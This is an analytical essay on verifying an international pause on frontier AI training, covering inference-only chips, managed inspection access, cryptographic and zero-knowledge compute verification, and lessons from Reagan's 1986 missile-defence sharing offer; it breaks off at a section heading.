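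Existing chips are harder to deal with. Governments would first have to find and register the vast majority of them, then verify that they weren't being used for large training runs while factories built up production of the new type. The old chips would be phased out as replacements arrived. In their Mint article, Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for work they had declared and opened to scrutiny.

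Stopping chip production could also help a pause survive. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models two countries that stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power. A country that starts six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with the leader in secret. After two years of adding chips, it would need only 5.7 months. The leader would then have less time to respond, so both countries would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement worthwhile for about 32 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement.

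Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and the results depend on assumed national payoffs. The model also leaves out the harm inspections might do to a country's security, which could make real agreements even shorter. But the model shows a real weakness in a pause that lets training-capable chips accumulate, and the hardwired version addresses it directly.

### Objections to the hardwired pause

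Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday intend their plan to slow AI down, and say people could go on using existing models. Companies may still dislike the hardware. When the American chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas, analysts quoted in Network World's *AMD to buy Taalas, maker of model-specific AI chips for enterprise inference* warned that customers would be buying a chip and a model together, and that both would lose their value when the model became outdated. The three professors expect a pause to reduce this problem because new frontier models would stop appearing. They accept that the owners of the approved models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

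Inference-only chips might also contribute to training. MIRI points out that a determined state might be able to train models, inefficiently, on some of today's specialised inference chips, so new ones would need to be designed to prevent it. Modern training also uses a lot of inference, because models learn partly from answers they generate, and IFP describes inference as central to training for this reason. A chip that runs only an approved model would be less useful for training, since it couldn't run the improved version. But it could still generate training data for a smaller number of training-capable chips, which makes the census of those chips more important.

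States might also cheat, but Fithian argues that they would have to do so on an enormous scale. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. The Mint article adds that a state would have to keep a huge fleet of chips busy while convincing everyone else that it was using them for something else. The article also treats the pause as a repeated game, in which a state that cheats today loses the benefits of cooperation later. That argument is weaker if one successful run would bring a lasting advantage, because the cheater may not care much about later cooperation.

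The plan depends on the United States and China both wanting to pause if each can confirm that the other is doing so. Holliday thinks the United States could stop alone for a while, though not for the full ten years, and that this might encourage China to join. He thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests a quicker domestic stopgap, in which governments could require companies to use all their computing power to run inference for outside customers. This would need no new chips, but inspectors would again have to establish what ordinary chips were doing.

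Better training methods are the main threat to a ten-year pause. If efficiency kept tripling every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,700 after three years and two after ten. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge that how long the pause could last depends on this rate. The rate would probably fall once researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs, especially if much of the past progress came from methods that work best at scale. The size of the drop is uncertain, and a state that kept its discoveries secret could be further ahead than its rivals realised.

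## Limiting what inspectors learn

The cameras, taps and interviews that would show A how B uses its chips would also reveal much that has nothing to do with the treaty. A's inspectors might find out which data centres work for B's army, how B's best company organises its training runs, and how quickly B could gather 100,000 chips in an emergency. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who come to confirm how much computing power a building holds and also see which security systems protect it. B may therefore want to refuse an inspection even if it is complying with the treaty.

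### Why arms control is rare

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that a trade-off between verification and security explains why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. In Daley's summary of their account, a state needs to see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The two can reach an agreement only if some level of access is enough for one and safe for the other, and often there is no such level. The 1963 quarrel over whether to allow three or seven inspections was partly about this. The problem is worst when a state can't learn enough from its own satellites and spies and has to enter places where permitted and forbidden work go on side by side.

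Some inspections reveal more than others, and narrow measurements are easier to accept. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors in Iraq partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security services to attack him, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used a neutron detector to tell one type of missile from another without taking the missiles apart, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

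Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use two variables to explain why the trade-off is harsher for some technologies. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. Integration is how deeply the technology has spread through the ordinary economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, they have to do so in places that hold many unrelated secrets. Missile silos are easy cases because they are large, stay put and have no civilian use. Biotechnology is harder because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons.

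AI data centres lie between the two. A large cluster is fixed and visible, like a silo, but it may run a shopping assistant and analyse intercepted messages on the same day, and its owner may be one of the country's most valuable companies. Data centres therefore do badly on integration, and also on distinguishability if the treaty forbids military uses.

Under the treaty between A and B, A needs to know only whether a training run used more than 10^26 operations without a declaration, not what the run is for. The choice of limit can make a technology easier to inspect, although the inspected building still contains secrets.

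### Managed access at chemical plants

Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, had to open an industry full of trade secrets to foreign inspectors. Their answer was managed access, in which the host may cover or withhold what is irrelevant to compliance. The convention's Verification Annex sets these time limits for a challenge inspection at an undeclared site, counted from the inspectors' arrival in the country:

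| Time | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The host receives the location of the site |
| Within 12 hours after arrival | Start recording all vehicles that leave the site |
| Within 36 hours | Take the inspectors to a perimeter around the site |
| Within 108 hours | Let them inside |
| For up to 84 hours in total | Allow the inspection, with extensions only by agreement |

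The two sides negotiate what the inspectors may see inside. The host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the hidden item is unrelated to the suspected violation.

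No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the evidence that this procedure would work in a real dispute comes from exercises. It would also work less well in a data centre than in a chemical plant. A nerve agent leaves traces on pipes and walls, but B could stop a forbidden training run and load a harmless job long before the 108 hours were over. Covering the equipment would make little difference because, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a human inspector in the same room as a computer "can learn essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. B's secrets would be safe, but A could not tell whether B had complied. Managed access could work for data centres if B's machines had already produced records that B could not alter, and if inspectors could test those records as narrowly as a chemist tests for a listed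 substance.

A treaty can partly make up for shallow access by making inspections stronger in other ways. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament, scores 31 arms control agreements on six features, including depth of access, the number of inspection mechanisms, the independence of the inspectors and whether inspections start automatically. A state could let its treaty partner cover more equipment in exchange for checks that the partner can't postpone.

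### Why the biological convention has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no standing inspection system. Its members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed.

One explanation in the Oxford report is that offensive and defensive biological work are so similar that inspectors would have had to gather information about the civilian biotechnology industry, perhaps including its trade secrets. Another is that the great powers doubted a secret violation would seriously threaten them. American and British officials considered biological weapons less useful than chemical ones, and President Richard Nixon is said to have remarked that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Daley adds ordinary political disputes over commercial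 confidentiality, defensive research and export controls, and thinks the nature of the technology made them harder to settle.

Commercial secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because chemical companies have trade secrets too and their governments accepted inspections. The technologies also differ, since an army needs tonnes of a chemical agent, while a laboratory can keep a dangerous microbe in a freezer and grow more when needed. Governments also wanted chemical verification more, and spent decades solving the problem before they would conclude the chemical convention.

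These explanations have different implications for AI. If fear for trade secrets was decisive in 2001, A and B will face the same obstacle at their data centres. If the low value of the weapons was decisive, A and B have less reason to accept a treaty without verification, because both consider advanced AI strategically vital. The two effects can also combine, because the more valuable the technology is, the more access A will demand and the more B will lose by granting it.

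### A data centre that both sides trust

The main technical proposals try to separate proof of compliance from everything else. The optimistic case is in Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, a popular article by the lead author of the Oxford report. The report's own design relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment, such as the hash of a file, hides the data but lets its owner prove later that the data have not changed. If B declares a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, a check would go roughly like this:

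1. Both states inspect the hardware in B's data centre and then monitor it, so that neither can tamper with it.
2. As the chips work, verification hardware produces commitments to the code, the data and the model weights. A receives these codes, and B keeps the data.
3. When A asks for a check, B sends the real data in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which the two states have built and secured together.
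4. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier commitments.
5. The computers then test whether the run followed the rules. A can supply some tests that B hasn't seen, so that B can't prepare for them.
6. Both states receive the result, and neither sees the other's data.

The verification hardware could be inside or outside the AI chips. Some current chips already offer confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data encrypted from outsiders and signs a statement of which software it ran. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, this can already prove that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. But A can't confirm the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so it has to trust the manufacturer to some extent. Network taps are simpler, and the two states could make them together in an older chip factory. The Oxford report suggests that the taps might need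 only several months of focused work, but says that the difficulty and cost of installing them at scale are uncertain.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), A's taps record a hash and a timestamp for all traffic into and out of the data centre, and B must later show that its declared jobs account for this traffic.

The neutral data centre is the hardest part to build, because it would hold both states' secrets in one building and so become a target for every intelligence agency. A could also write a test that appears to check the size of a run but hides pieces of B's model in its answers. B therefore needs a way to confirm what a secret test does, and the report lists such methods among work still to be done. Signed statements from the chips don't solve this. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026)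 points out that they show that certain code ran, but not that it enforced the right disclosure rule.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* tries to avoid the need for chips that both sides trust by having computers repeat the work and comparing the results. In *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, B can repeat a job on its own computers inside an enclosure that A controls, or A can repeat it on A's computers inside an enclosure that B controls. In either case, each state can trust either the computers or the enclosure. The third option is a mathematical proof.

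### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has a red ball and a green ball that feel identical, and wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. He takes one in each hand, puts his hands behind his back, decides whether to swap the balls, and shows them again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess and would be right half the time, so the chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is about one in a million.

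He still doesn't know which ball is red. He knew each time whether he had swapped them, so he could have written down the correct answers himself. Likewise, under the formal definition in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026), the verifier could have used public information alone to work out anything it could work out from the exchange.

B would commit to the numbers from a training run and then prove that they satisfy a rule. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) propose in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that a developer first commit to a private description of the model and the training method. During the run, the developer's machines commit to intermediate results while devices observe the network traffic. A proof then shows that these results follow from one another by the arithmetic the chips actually did. Without revealing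 the model's design, it could also show that a rule held throughout, such as a limit of 10^27 total operations.

Peigné and colleagues estimate that engineers could have a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, around mid-2029, and that it would add less than 10% to the work of training. They expect special verification chips to take six to ten years. These estimates are uncertain because the proposal lists 13 open research and engineering problems. The proposal also covers only the initial training of dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. Many other large models, including DeepSeek's V3, use only some of their weights at a time, and developers train models further after the initial stage.

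Proofs that require less computation tend to disclose more. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes its method as not zero-knowledge because it reveals some of the model's internal values to the verifier.

Mathematical proof alone is also unsuitable for some questions. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI-designed drug, whose properties someone has to measure in a laboratory. It also cites earlier results that limit how short a proof can be when a computation depends on such outside judgements, even if the proof doesn't need to protect privacy. A and B could use zero-knowledge proofs to count operations, but deciding whether a model would help an amateur make a weapon needs experiments and human judgement.

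### Measuring what a check gives away

Even with a perfect proof, inspectors can see some details of how an AI service runs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that a service used the model it claims, lists what an observer can still learn, including how much text each request produced, the length of the model's hidden reasoning, the timing of its answers, the dates of model updates and any declared outages. The design deliberately leaves out a running count of all requests, which would show how busy the service is.

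*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* warns that the timing of jobs at a shared laboratory can disclose a research strategy even if nobody can read the data. Similarly, A might notice that B starts a large job every Monday and usually stops it by Wednesday, and conclude that B's new training method keeps failing.

Researchers measure what an inspection discloses in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question and at best halves the remaining possibilities. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) applies this measure to an AI auditor that runs inside sealed hardware, reads private files and gives the verifier only signed results. The system limits the number of questions, which keeps the leak to about 80 bits a session. A one-terabyte set of model weights has 8 trillion bits, so the verifier would need about 100 billion sessions to copy it. But 20 bits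 are enough to identify one building among a million. A limit that protects the weights can therefore still reveal the location of the inspected party's most important military site.

The number is a calculated limit that holds only if the sealed hardware works. One version of the system also sends some of the private material to the company that runs the auditing model. Neither A nor B would want that company in the other's country.

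Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks. He considers it a useful demonstration of method, but not evidence that a whole treaty regime could withstand a hostile state. Testing tasks separately doesn't capture what a state can learn by combining the results of many checks with satellite images, hiring records and stolen documents.

### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

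Daley argues that fear of spying and doubt about compliance reinforce each other. Suppose state A is inspecting state B. B worries about what A can infer, so it provides less data. A becomes less certain that B is complying, and opponents of the treaty in A's legislature use the uncertainty to demand more access, which worries B further. AI makes this worse, since software that helps A spot a forbidden run also helps it draw other conclusions from the same data. B also has to consider what A's future software could find in records that A stores today.

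Suppose the treaty in the example is worth 20 points to B, before subtracting the secrets it loses to checks. A needs 51 random checks to deter B, as before, because its analysts recognise a forbidden run only half the time. If B loses 0.3 points' worth of secrets per check, its total loss is 15.3 points and it still gains from the treaty. Better software then lets A recognise the run every time, so A needs only 26 checks. If the same software raises B's loss to 0.5 points per check, the total falls to 13 and the treaty becomes more attractive to B. If it raises the loss to 1 point, the total is 26 and B rejects the treaty.

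So Daley's claim holds when the loss per check grows faster than the number of checks falls, or when A keeps asking for the old number. Physical measurements of chips may be such a case. According to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), readings from a chip's own sensors reliably reveal language-model training if the operator is honest. A dishonest operator could replay old readings, so the verifier has a reason to attach its own probe to the power supply. But researchers have used such signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, so B has a reason to refuse the probe.

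Satellites made some Cold War treaties possible because they let each government count the other's missiles without entering its bases. If a government's spies already know what its inspectors would see in another country, an inspection reveals little more. Governments have also accepted serious disclosures when they wanted an agreement enough. Baker notes that the INF Treaty and the later START agreements required the parties to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

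A check that reported only "compliant" or "not compliant" would avoid much of the problem, because better software can't extract a secret from an answer that doesn't contain it. But if A knew that a run used between 10^25 and 10^27 operations and could choose a new threshold for each check, it could work out the size of the run to within half a percent from ten answers. The treaty would therefore have to fix the question and limit how often A may ask it. B should also run the check on a fixed schedule, whether or not it has a large job, so that A learns nothing from the timing.

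Daley would add limits on how long the inspecting state may keep the data, and records that let the inspected state confirm what was collected and passed on. He calls this property filterability and admits that nobody has shown it can work for AI computing against a hostile state. Rules about the official data channels also don't bind the inspecting state's intelligence agencies.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a working draft on this kind of verification, acknowledges that a "compliant" result covers only the chips connected to the system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that only one analysis supports the claim that states could detect a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, and that analysis doesn't establish how small a site they could detect. A will therefore want other information about B, which could reveal things B wants to keep secret even if the check itself reveals very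 little.

If the result is "not compliant", A will ask for details, because the result leaves doubt about whether B cheated. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating, and the check catches 90% of cheaters but wrongly flags an honest state 5% of the time. After an alarm, the chance that B has cheated is 67%, which is too high for A to ignore but too low for it to abandon the treaty. B can limit what it reveals if the treaty already sets out what follows, perhaps a second automatic check, then a larger sample in the neutral data centre, and a visit under managed access only if the doubt remains. Even an honest B would sometimes have to reveal more than one bit, and it should take this into account before it signs.

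## Learning from the 1986 offer to share missile defences

In July 1986 President Ronald Reagan offered the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a bargain with the same parts as the one A and B need. Both countries would limit their work on missile defences for some years, each could watch the other's tests, and a country that wanted to deploy a defence would first have to offer to share it. The two leaders came close to a much larger agreement at Reykjavik in October but did not reach it. Both governments' records of the talks are now public, so a drafter can see what each leader thought of the terms.

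### The treaty already in force

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972. They limited defences because a country that could stop most of its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first. Each could keep a small number of interceptors at fixed sites on land. Two of the treaty's articles, reprinted by the National Academies Press, deal with testing. Article V forbids both sides to develop, test or deploy defences, or parts of them, that are mobile on land or based at sea, in the air or in space. Article IV exempts systems at agreed test ranges from the limits on deployment, but allows each side no more than 15 launchers at those ranges.

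The treaty doesn't restrict research, and it doesn't define when research becomes development. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a side took a prototype out of the laboratory for field testing. That line was practical because satellites can detect field tests but not work inside a laboratory.

The negotiators also had to allow for defences that nobody had built yet, such as lasers. Article II describes a defence as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. An attached text, Agreed Statement D (available from the Federation of American Scientists, FAS), covers future systems based on "other physical principles" that could replace those parts. If such systems appeared, the two sides would discuss and try to agree on specific limits. Statement D leaves open whether a side may develop and test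 a new system in the meantime.

### The narrow and broad readings

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences, some of them in space, against nuclear missiles. In June 1985 the State Department's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* still described the research as "wholly compatible" with the ABM Treaty. That October the administration announced a new interpretation of the treaty, under which it could also develop and test lasers and other new technologies in space.

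Supporters of this broad reading argued that Article II defined a missile defence by the parts used in 1972, so Article V banned only space-based versions of those parts. In their view, only Statement D governed newer technology, and it restricted only deployment. According to *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's files, Statement D would have been superfluous if the articles had already covered future systems. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, also argued from the negotiating record that Soviet negotiators had resisted American attempts to ban future technologies and had never clearly bound themselves, so the United States wasn't bound either.

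Defenders of the narrow reading replied that the word "currently" showed the definition was meant to cover new technologies as they emerged, so Article V banned every space-based defence, whatever technology it used. They argued that Statement D was still needed because the treaty allowed some fixed defences on land, and the parties needed a rule for a fixed laser. Statement D begins by referring to Article III, which governs those deployments. They also pointed to officials who had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban covered new technologies. Senator Sam Nunn examined the classified negotiating papers in 1987 and also sided with the narrow reading.

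The narrow reading seems stronger because it gives every provision a purpose. The broad reading would let a country test a laser in orbit under a treaty that bans space-based defences. But the text was loose enough for a government that badly wanted the broad reading to adopt it.

The administration never fully acted on its interpretation. Reagan's directive of 11 October 1985 declared the broad reading correct but left SDI within the narrow one. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*, sent to Reagan in September 1986, kept open the option of restructuring the programme later. Supporters wanted him to use that option. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence*, for instance, claimed that the broad reading would allow faster and cheaper investigation of SDI technologies. According to RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University,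 Western European allies disagreed with the broad reading, and the arms talks in Geneva stalled. From 1987, Congress in effect refused to pay for tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and the Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

Washington and Moscow later set numerical limits on tests of defences against shorter-range missiles. Their 1997 statement, in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997), limited test targets to a speed of 5 kilometres a second and a range of 3,500 kilometres, both of which an observer could measure. However, each country still had to decide for itself whether its faster interceptors complied with the ABM Treaty, as the Congressional Research Service report *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation* explains. The resulting agreements never entered into force, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

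A and B could face a similar dispute if someone invents a way to build powerful AI that falls outside their treaty's definition of a training run. If they had only promised to discuss new methods, either state could argue that it was free to use them until the talks ended. The treaty should therefore also include an interim rule, such as a ban on using a new method above an agreed scale without the other state's consent.

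### What Reagan offered in July 1986

The idea was simpler when Reagan first described it to his advisers in June. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wanted to invite the other side to any tests of a missile defence. Once tests witnessed by both sides had shown that a system worked, its owner would share it. Neither side would deploy a defence until they had agreed on reductions in ballistic missiles.

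His letter to Gorbachev of 25 July was more complicated. Poindexter's September paper restates its terms:

1. Through 1991, both sides limit themselves to the research, development and testing that the ABM Treaty permits. They use this time to find out whether advanced defences are technically feasible. Each has a right to observe the other's tests, under procedures they still have to agree.
2. After that, either side may decide that such defences are feasible. If it wants to deploy one, it must offer a plan for sharing the benefits and eliminating both sides' offensive ballistic missiles.
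3. The two sides negotiate over the plan for up to two years.
4. If they don't agree, either side may deploy its defence after giving six months' notice.

Reagan proposed to sign a treaty straight away that would oblige the United States to share its missile defences, but the obligation depended on a further agreement to eliminate the missiles. If that agreement was never reached, the United States could have deployed a defence by mid-1994 without sharing anything.

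American officials disagreed about how much the letter conceded. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, thought that seven and a half years without deployment would reduce SDI to a bargaining chip and demoralise its supporters in Congress. Peter Rodman disputed this. In *Electronic Message From Peter Rodman of the National Security Council Staff*, he advised Poindexter to tell Congress that the United States had not promised any delay, since the letter matched the schedule already expected for SDI.

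A memorandum written 11 days before the letter supports Rodman. It is in the Reagan Library folder *Matlock Chron July 1986 (3)* (1986), part of the papers of White House adviser Jack Matlock. According to the memorandum, the United States might field nuclear-armed interceptors within six to nine years, but these could protect only hardened military targets. Other SDI components could not credibly be fielded for at least 13 to 15 years, or until about 1999 to 2001. The promise to wait until 1994 would therefore not have delayed most of the programme.

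Two months after sending the letter, the US government was still arguing about what it meant. Paul Nitze, an adviser at the State Department, wanted the existing ABM limits to last through the two years of negotiation. The other agencies wanted to relax them during the talks so that each side could test defences based on new principles, and Poindexter's paper adopted their view. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought the letter proposed a single treaty to sign and ratify at once, while Poindexter's staff thought it proposed an agreement containing a second treaty, which would take effect only when someone decided to deploy. Poindexter worried that Weinberger's version would produce headlines about scrapping the ABM Treaty immediately.

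The right to observe tests was the easiest part of the offer to understand, and A and B could use something like it. Soviet observers might have seen whether a laser hit its target, but they could not have settled whether the ABM Treaty permitted the test, because that depended on how the treaty was read, which was in dispute. One successful shot also wouldn't have shown that a whole defence would work against a large attack.

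### Gorbachev and the milk factories

Gorbachev replied in a September letter, now in the National Security Archive, that work on space defences should stay in laboratories and that both sides should keep strictly to the ABM Treaty for up to 15 years. When the two leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 October, he again demanded that the work stay in laboratories, but shortened the treaty period to ten years.

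That afternoon Reagan offered to sign a treaty that would commit the United States to share the benefits of its defences as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Gorbachev saying that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't even let the Soviet Union have oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or milk factories. He said that giving away its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought others would not receive its benefits, and Gorbachev replied that he doubted Reagan knew what the project contained.

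Gorbachev judged the promise by what Washington was already doing. American export controls kept ordinary industrial goods from Soviet buyers, and Reagan didn't offer to relax them as a first step. Reagan's assurance was also personal, and he would leave office in January 1989, almost three years before the letter allowed anyone to start the sharing procedure.

Gorbachev also said at that meeting that the Soviet Union would not build such a defence and would respond to SDI by other means. Even a completely believable offer might therefore have been worth little to him.

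### One word or a principle

By the final session on 12 October, both sides had agreed on a ten-year period. Their main remaining dispute was over what they could test during it. The table compares the two final texts with the earlier American proposals.

| Proposal | Testing | Sharing | Deployment if the sides disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan's guidance, June | Research continues at its current pace; the other side may watch tests | Each side shares its system after joint tests show that it works | Not until they agree on missile reductions |
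| Reagan's letter, July | What the ABM Treaty permits, with a right to observe | Benefits only, if both sides agree to eliminate ballistic missiles | Allowed after up to two years of talks and six months' notice |
| Final American text, October | What the ABM Treaty permits | Not mentioned | Allowed after ten years |
| Final Soviet text, October | No tests of space components in space, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories" | Not mentioned | Left to negotiation after ten years |

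The written American proposal no longer included sharing the missile defence. Reagan said during the session that the Soviet side could have the defence if it wanted it, but neither final text would have required him to provide it.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) shows that Gorbachev noticed at once that the American text left out laboratories. He asked whether this was deliberate, and Reagan said it was. The text instead allowed testing "permitted by the ABM Treaty", and the two governments had disagreed for a year about what the treaty permitted. Reagan wanted negotiators in Geneva to settle that later. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use the delay to test weapons in space while the Soviet Union gave up its missiles.

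Neither Reagan nor Gorbachev defined "laboratory". Reagan said that researchers eventually had to go outdoors to test what they had made. Gorbachev suggested adding the word "experimental", which he said would cover mock-ups, prototypes and samples, provided the work stayed in laboratories. This suggestion appears only in the American record. In the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), he contrasts the laboratory with the atmosphere and space. He apparently cared more about where a test took place than about how finished the device was.

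The Soviet text was awkward too. It prohibited tests in space and then made an exception for laboratories. Taken literally, the exception either has no effect or allows a laboratory in orbit. The text mentioned only space components, so it was also narrower than what Gorbachev demanded aloud. Reagan later complained, in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, that Moscow had tried to make the ABM Treaty stricter than its own terms. His complaint is a fair description of the spoken demand but is less fair to the written text, which was close to the narrow reading of Article V.

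Near the end, the two records differ on the point the leaders were arguing about, the distinction between research and testing. In the American version, Gorbachev offered to sign in two minutes if they could agree to ban "research in space", while in the Soviet version he offered to sign if Reagan would ban "tests in space". A ban on research would have covered much more. The difference may come from translation or note-taking.

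Reagan said he and Gorbachev should not lose the agreement over one word. Gorbachev said it was a matter of principle, and that Moscow would call him a fool if he let the United States develop a space defence while both sides were disarming. The two men left after Reagan said that he had promised Americans not to give up SDI and that accepting the word would badly hurt him at home.

### Why they failed

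Some evidence suggests that better wording could have saved the agreement. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at ground sites, but not in space. The National Security Archive (2006) concludes that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula for further research. If he had offered the new position in Reykjavik, the leaders could have argued about a list of permitted places and devices.

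Matlock later argued that the laboratory limit would have done little harm to a programme at such an early stage. The July memorandum in his files partly supports him. The directed-energy weapons it describes, such as lasers, needed at least another ten years of development, and the basic physics of some was still unproven. But the memorandum also says that methods for telling warheads from decoys in space might be ready for testing within five years. Those tests would probably have had to take place in space, so the limit could have delayed an important part of the system.

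Wording alone doesn't explain the failure to agree, because both men understood what effect the missing word would have. The Americans also showed little interest in a more exact text afterwards. In November, Secretary of State George Shultz refused to discuss new Soviet proposals on which activities the ABM Treaty allowed.

Gorbachev did not believe the offer to share, which helps explain why it did nothing to reduce his worry about testing. In the experts' overnight meeting, his adviser Georgy Arbatov said the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust". The National Security Archive suggests that Gorbachev could have accepted the promise anyway and left Reagan to deliver it despite fierce opposition from the American military and foreign policy establishment. Reagan might then have had to honour the promise or withdraw it publicly. But Gorbachev would still have had to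 accept the space tests first, and he had no use for a shared defence that came years later.

The two governments' opposed aims probably mattered most. In June 1986 Shultz had said the key American aim was to "lock in SDI" for later administrations, according to Rodman's account of his meeting with Reagan. Gorbachev wanted a stronger ABM Treaty while both sides reduced their missiles, because he feared a defence that could destroy the remaining Soviet missiles. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021), a former Soviet negotiator's account, also gives missile defence as the main reason the 1985 and 1986 summits failed.

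These aims were partly compatible. Gorbachev told Reagan that he wasn't trying to bury SDI and would accept ten years of laboratory work on it. The Soviet shift on 30 October also suggests that the two sides' minimum demands had moved closer, leaving tests in space as the remaining disagreement. Poor drafting made that disagreement harder to resolve, but one side still had to give way.

### Four gaps in the sharing clause

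The July letter would have been a weak sharing clause even if Gorbachev had trusted Reagan, partly because it did not define "technically feasible". The SDI memorandum shows that the phrase could have many meanings. A laser might work in a test and still be easy to shoot down. Designers had moved their planned laser stations to much higher orbits to protect them, which meant the lasers had to be at least a hundred times brighter. A system might also survive an attack but be unaffordable. Some designs would have put 50 to 100 million pounds of equipment into orbit, and launching it would have cost $150 billion to $300 billion at the space shuttle's price of about $3,000 a pound.

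The administration had stricter criteria for deployment. According to a paper published by the Reagan Library (2025), a defence had to destroy enough of an attack to deny the attacker confidence of success. The United States also had to be able to maintain and strengthen it in ways that the Soviet Union would find too costly or difficult to counter. These criteria are more useful than "feasible", although the second depends on guesses about the rival's budget and technology. Poindexter's paper left the criteria unchanged, but the letter did not make sharing depend on them.

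Secondly, each side would have judged feasibility for itself, with no independent check, and would have had to offer a plan only if it decided to deploy. If the United States had built a working defence and kept it in storage, it would have had no obligation to the Soviet Union. In the June version, the trigger was the results of jointly witnessed tests, which gave the other side at least some evidence to argue from. For their own trigger, A and B would have to specify both the tests and the body that scores them.

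Third, the letter promised to share "the benefits" without listing them. They could have been complete interceptors, the designs, warnings of an attack, or just an American promise to shoot down missiles aimed at Moscow. In June, Reagan had spoken of sharing the system itself. The change to "benefits" left American negotiators freer to decide what to share, and Gorbachev had less reason to expect any particular machine. If one party promised another the benefits of a model that finds software flaws, the second might expect the model's weights but receive a monthly list of repairs.

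Finally, the owner of the defence would have lost nothing by refusing to share it. It could have offered a plan its rival was bound to reject, negotiated for two years, given notice and deployed. The two-year deadline would have put pressure mainly on the Soviet Union, which had no plans to build a similar system.

If A and B copied these terms, A could announce that its new model was feasible, make an unacceptable offer and exceed the ceiling of 10^27 operations 30 months later. If training efficiency tripled every year, A could by then stay within the ceiling and still train a model as good as one that took 1.6 × 10^28 operations at the start. The wait would therefore restrain A much less than its length suggests.

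Reagan's June version would have dealt with this problem by barring both sides from deploying a defence without an agreement on missile reductions. If the talks failed, the side with a working defence would have been unable to deploy it. But Moscow could have blocked SDI indefinitely by refusing every agreement, which may be why the letter included a way out.

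## Writing the duty to share

Gorbachev could not tell from Reagan's 1986 offer exactly when the United States would have to share its missile defences, or what it would hand over. For B's leaders to believe A's promise, the clause has to specify what triggers the duty to share, what A must provide, who receives it and on what conditions, and whether sharing waits for inspections.

### What starts the duty

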